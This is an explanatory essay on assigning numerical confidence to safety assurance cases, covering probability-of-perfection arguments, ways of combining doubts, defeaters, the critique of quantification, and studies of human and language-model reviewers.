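An assurance case can have evidence for every claim and still leave doubt about its conclusion, because any piece of evidence may be wrong. Safety targets, such as those in aviation, are often probabilities, which a proof does not supply. Some researchers therefore assign probabilities to the claims in an assurance case and calculate the confidence in its conclusion. Others distrust such numbers and prefer to list the reasons for doubt and answer them one by one.

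### Verification as evidence that software is perfect

Rushby builds on an idea from the reliability researcher Bev Littlewood. Verification cannot show that software is perfect, but it can make perfection more likely. An assessor can then estimate the chance that the software is imperfect. Perfect software never fails in operation, so

P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect).

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the software is imperfect, and imperfect software would fail one in every 1,000 times it is needed. The chance of failure each time is then 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. Failure-free test runs can support the one-in-1,000 figure. An assessor with no basis for that figure can assume that imperfect software always fails, which gives a cautious upper limit of 10%.

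Multiplying two best estimates can understate the risk. Suppose the assessor thinks it equally likely that the developers were careful or careless. For careful developers the two estimates are 0.02 and 0.0002, and for careless ones 0.18 and 0.0018. The averages are still 0.1 and 0.001, which multiply to 0.0001, but the average of the two products is 0.000164, which is 64% higher.

The first number is hard to obtain. Rushby suggests imagining all the programs that comparable teams might have written for the same task, and asking what share would be imperfect. To show from records that this share is below 10%, with 95% confidence, an assessor would need about 29 such programs, all of them perfect. To show that it is below one in 10,000, the assessor would need about 30,000. Nobody has records on that scale, and a program with no known faults may still have unknown ones, so in practice the number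 is an expert's judgment.

Rushby thinks an expert could justify a chance of error of about one in 10,000 for a small, simple, thoroughly checked program. He allows about that much each for errors in the formal statements and gaps in the analysis, and one in 100,000 for an unsound tool. The last figure would be far too low for the neural network verifiers that wrongly returned "holds" on SoundnessBench.

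The calculation does not help with a trained detector already known to make mistakes. The detector's chance of imperfection is 1, so the formula just returns its failure rate. Rushby proposes pairing a complex component with a simple, verified monitor. For example, the car's detector might miss one obstacle in 1,000, while a short conventional program brakes whenever the radar shows something close ahead. If this monitor has a 10% chance of being imperfect, the chance that both miss an obstacle is at most one in 10,000.

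The detector's failure rate can be multiplied by the monitor's chance of imperfection because whether the monitor is perfect doesn't depend on which obstacle comes next. The failure rates of two detectors can't simply be multiplied, since an obstacle that one misses may also be hard for the other. But a perfect monitor must catch everything the detector misses, so if engineers know that the monitor's radar sometimes overlooks pedestrians, its chance of imperfection is 1.

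### How doubts add up

An assurance case usually depends on many assumptions. The chance that at least one of them is false is at most the sum of their separate chances of being false. If engineers are 99% confident in each of ten assumptions, they can therefore be at least 90% confident that all ten are true, or 90.4% confident if the assumptions are independent. With 100 such assumptions, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero, and the confidence is only about 37% if they are independent.

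Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend adding doubts or multiplying confidences for general use. Both methods give very low confidence for any large case, largely regardless of how its argument works. Bloomfield and Rushby now choose a formula according to how the claims support the conclusion. The table shows the results of several formulas for three claims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

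| How the claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| all must be true, and they may be related in any way | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 55% |
| all must be true, and they are independent | product of the confidences | 61% |
| each covers an equal, separate share of the hazards | average | 85% |
| they all remove the same doubts | highest confidence | 90% |
| they are independent checks of the same thing | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

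An assessor who picks the wrong row can therefore make a weak argument look excellent. The choice also mattered in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which considers the claim that a company would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The company has to detect a new kind of cyberattack, revise its safety case and switch the system off. Confidence in these steps was 48%, 81% and 56% respectively. Adding the doubts gives a guaranteed confidence of zero, while multiplying the confidences gives 22%. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that 22% is exactly right, because each figure already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

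### Why a second tool may add little

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of errors. If they miss errors independently, together they miss 1%. Now suppose the second check misses half of the errors the first one missed. Out of 1,000 errors, the first check misses 100, and the second misses 50 of those and 50 others. Each still misses 10%, but together they miss 5%.

Tools can share errors because they share code, as the two verifiers with the same pooling bug did. Separately written programs can also fail together. Three programs that each fail once in 1,000 times would all fail together once in a billion times if their failures were independent. Rushby cites experiments and theoretical work showing that such programs fail together too often for engineers to rely on this figure. A joint failure rate low enough to be useful is also too low for engineers to measure.

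A shared specification has a similar effect. Bloomfield and Rushby model a project in which developers derive both the program and the code that decides whether it passes its tests from one specification. With the figures they chose, an incorrect program passes its tests 33% of the time. This falls to 13% if the project first requires a favourable review of how testable the specification is. They say they made up the figures, so the model only illustrates how a bad specification can weaken the tests that should reveal it.

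Their formula can give too low a confidence when independence is in doubt. In one example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90%. If the two methods are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. The authors then multiply this by 90%, their confidence that the methods are independent enough, and get just under 90%. That is less than testing gave by itself, although the tests would be no weaker even if static analysis added nothing.

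### The dispute over numerical confidence

Graydon and Holloway's study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), examined 12 techniques. The usual evidence for a technique was a worked example with a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway changed such examples and got implausible results from nine of the 12 techniques.

One technique gave a score of 0.80 for the safety of a system with 21 hazards. Replacing the favourable evidence about one hazard with strongly unfavourable evidence lowered the score only to 0.77, which still counted as acceptable. Then describing 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard lowered it to 0.08, although the system and the evidence about it had not changed.

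In an example for another technique, 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete led to 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. Lowering confidence in the list to 0.1% lowered confidence in safety only to 86.4%, which is too high for someone almost certain that a hazard is missing.

Graydon and Holloway object that nobody has shown these techniques to be reliable enough for deciding whether to put a critical system into service, and that a figure's precision can lead people to trust it too much. They do not dispute probability theory itself.

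Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these results because they calculate confidence only after reviewers have judged every claim true. Strong evidence that a hazard remains would stop the process before any calculation. They also multiply by the confidence that a reasoning step's conditions hold, so near-certainty that the hazard list is incomplete would reduce confidence in safety to almost zero.

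Another criticism is that splitting a claim can change the average confidence. Two claims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten claims of 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because each smaller claim would normally have less evidence behind it. Weighting also keeps the average at 72.5% if the ten new claims share the weight of the old one, but someone still has to choose the weights.

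These replies answer the counterexamples by relying on reviewers to reject bad claims first. They do not provide the evidence Graydon and Holloway asked for, such as studies showing that different assessors reach similar figures for the same case, or that systems with higher figures have fewer accidents.

Avoiding numbers has risks too. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. But they also mention that managers relied on numerical risk estimates before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, although engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather.

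Rough numbers can at least show where more work would help. Suppose a car fails once in a million trips if its assurance argument is right, and once in 1,000 if it is wrong. With 99% confidence in the argument, the overall rate is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or about 11 failures per million trips. Ten of the 11 come from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so improving the car further under the same argument would achieve little.

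### Listing and answering reasons for doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby use such calculations only as a supplement. Their main method, set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), is to search systematically for reasons for doubt, called "defeaters", and record them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a crash on the test track. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as the fact that all the brake tests used new tyres.

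Developers must either answer each doubt or show that the remaining risk is negligible. They aim for a case so well supported that no credible new information would change the verdict. Minor doubts can still add up, so 10 unresolved warnings from an analysis tool might be acceptable when 100 would not be.

For the braking car, one claim is that the camera stub matches the real detector. An engineer might assign this claim 99% confidence and investigate no further. With Assurance 2.0, a reviewer could record the doubt "the detector may respond late when the computer is busy". Someone would then have to measure the delay and would find the 0.5 s responses, so the team would have to change the design to resolve the doubt.

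The method leaves important decisions to judgment. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applied it to protection against cyberattacks and found that practitioners had to propose their own thresholds. The method also cannot address doubts that nobody has raised. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) could help, because it sorts doubts from published safety cases into categories that reviewers can work through. The paper left user testing to future work.

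### Do reviewers find the flaws?

Both approaches depend on reviewers, and there is little evidence about how well reviewers judge arguments. Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment in which Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to rate steps in arguments on a five-point scale. When the same student rated the same step twice, the two ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on the kind of step. The experiment measured only consistency, and experienced reviewers might do better than students.

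Language models could read a long assurance case more cheaply than people can. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, asked four models to review four published cases, including those for a lane-keeping system and a medical pump. Each model judged each case on four criteria, with three styles of instruction and five repetitions of each combination, producing 960 reviews.

The models' average ratings looked similar, ranging from 2.5 to 3.75 on a scale from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed), but their ratings of individual cases mostly disagreed. Their agreement scores ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

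Some comments were useful, such as DeepSeek-R1's comment that the pump's assurance case contained no evidence for the claim that the pump prevents overdoses. But models also referred to nonexistent parts of a case and overlooked duplicate labels they had been told to list. Step-by-step instructions made the reviews much more specific.

One of the researchers rated all the reviews, and there was no agreed list of flaws to compare them with, so we can't tell from the study what share of the flaws the models found. The models are also well behind those available at the end of 2026. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), a review for NASA, Graydon and Lehman asked whether there was "any science behind the buzz" about such uses. According to Yu and colleagues, Graydon and Lehman concluded that a definitive answer would need more research.

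Researchers also use language models to suggest defeaters, and *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) addresses how to judge the quality of those suggestions automatically. Planting flaws, as SoundnessBench does for verifiers, would be a more direct test of any human or machine reviewer. For example, a researcher could delete the claim "the tool is sound" from the braking car's case and count how many reviewers notice.

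### Arguments written to persuade

A company that wants to sell a car has good reason to make the argument for its safety look convincing. Graydon and Holloway note that common definitions even require an assurance case to be "compelling". Rushby (2015) warns in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Reviewers also usually know less about the system than its developers do. Yu and colleagues mention that the case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers faced with so much material may check mainly its presentation.

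One defence of assurance arguments is that an argument is easier to challenge when it is written down. DO-178C lists 71 objectives for the most critical software but, as Rushby points out, does not explain why meeting them is enough. Fixed rules can also discourage thought. Graydon and Holloway recount that a British committee concluded this about workplace safety in the 1970s, and that Britain then introduced safety cases.

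Rushby defended standards in 2015 on the grounds that no serious airliner incident had been traced to faulty software, leaving aside faulty requirements. He added that this record may not apply to new kinds of systems. A car that relies on a trained detector is one such system.

Assurance 2.0 is meant to counter confirmation bias by making the search for doubts part of the job. But if the manufacturer also writes the list of doubts, it can choose the ones it knows how to answer. Independent audits, which the British system requires, reduce this problem. The Assurance 2.0 manifesto also mentions "countercases", which are arguments against the claim. For the braking car, an outside team could start from the claim "the car will hit a pedestrian" and look for evidence to support it, although the team would need the manufacturer's permission to examine the detector and its test data.
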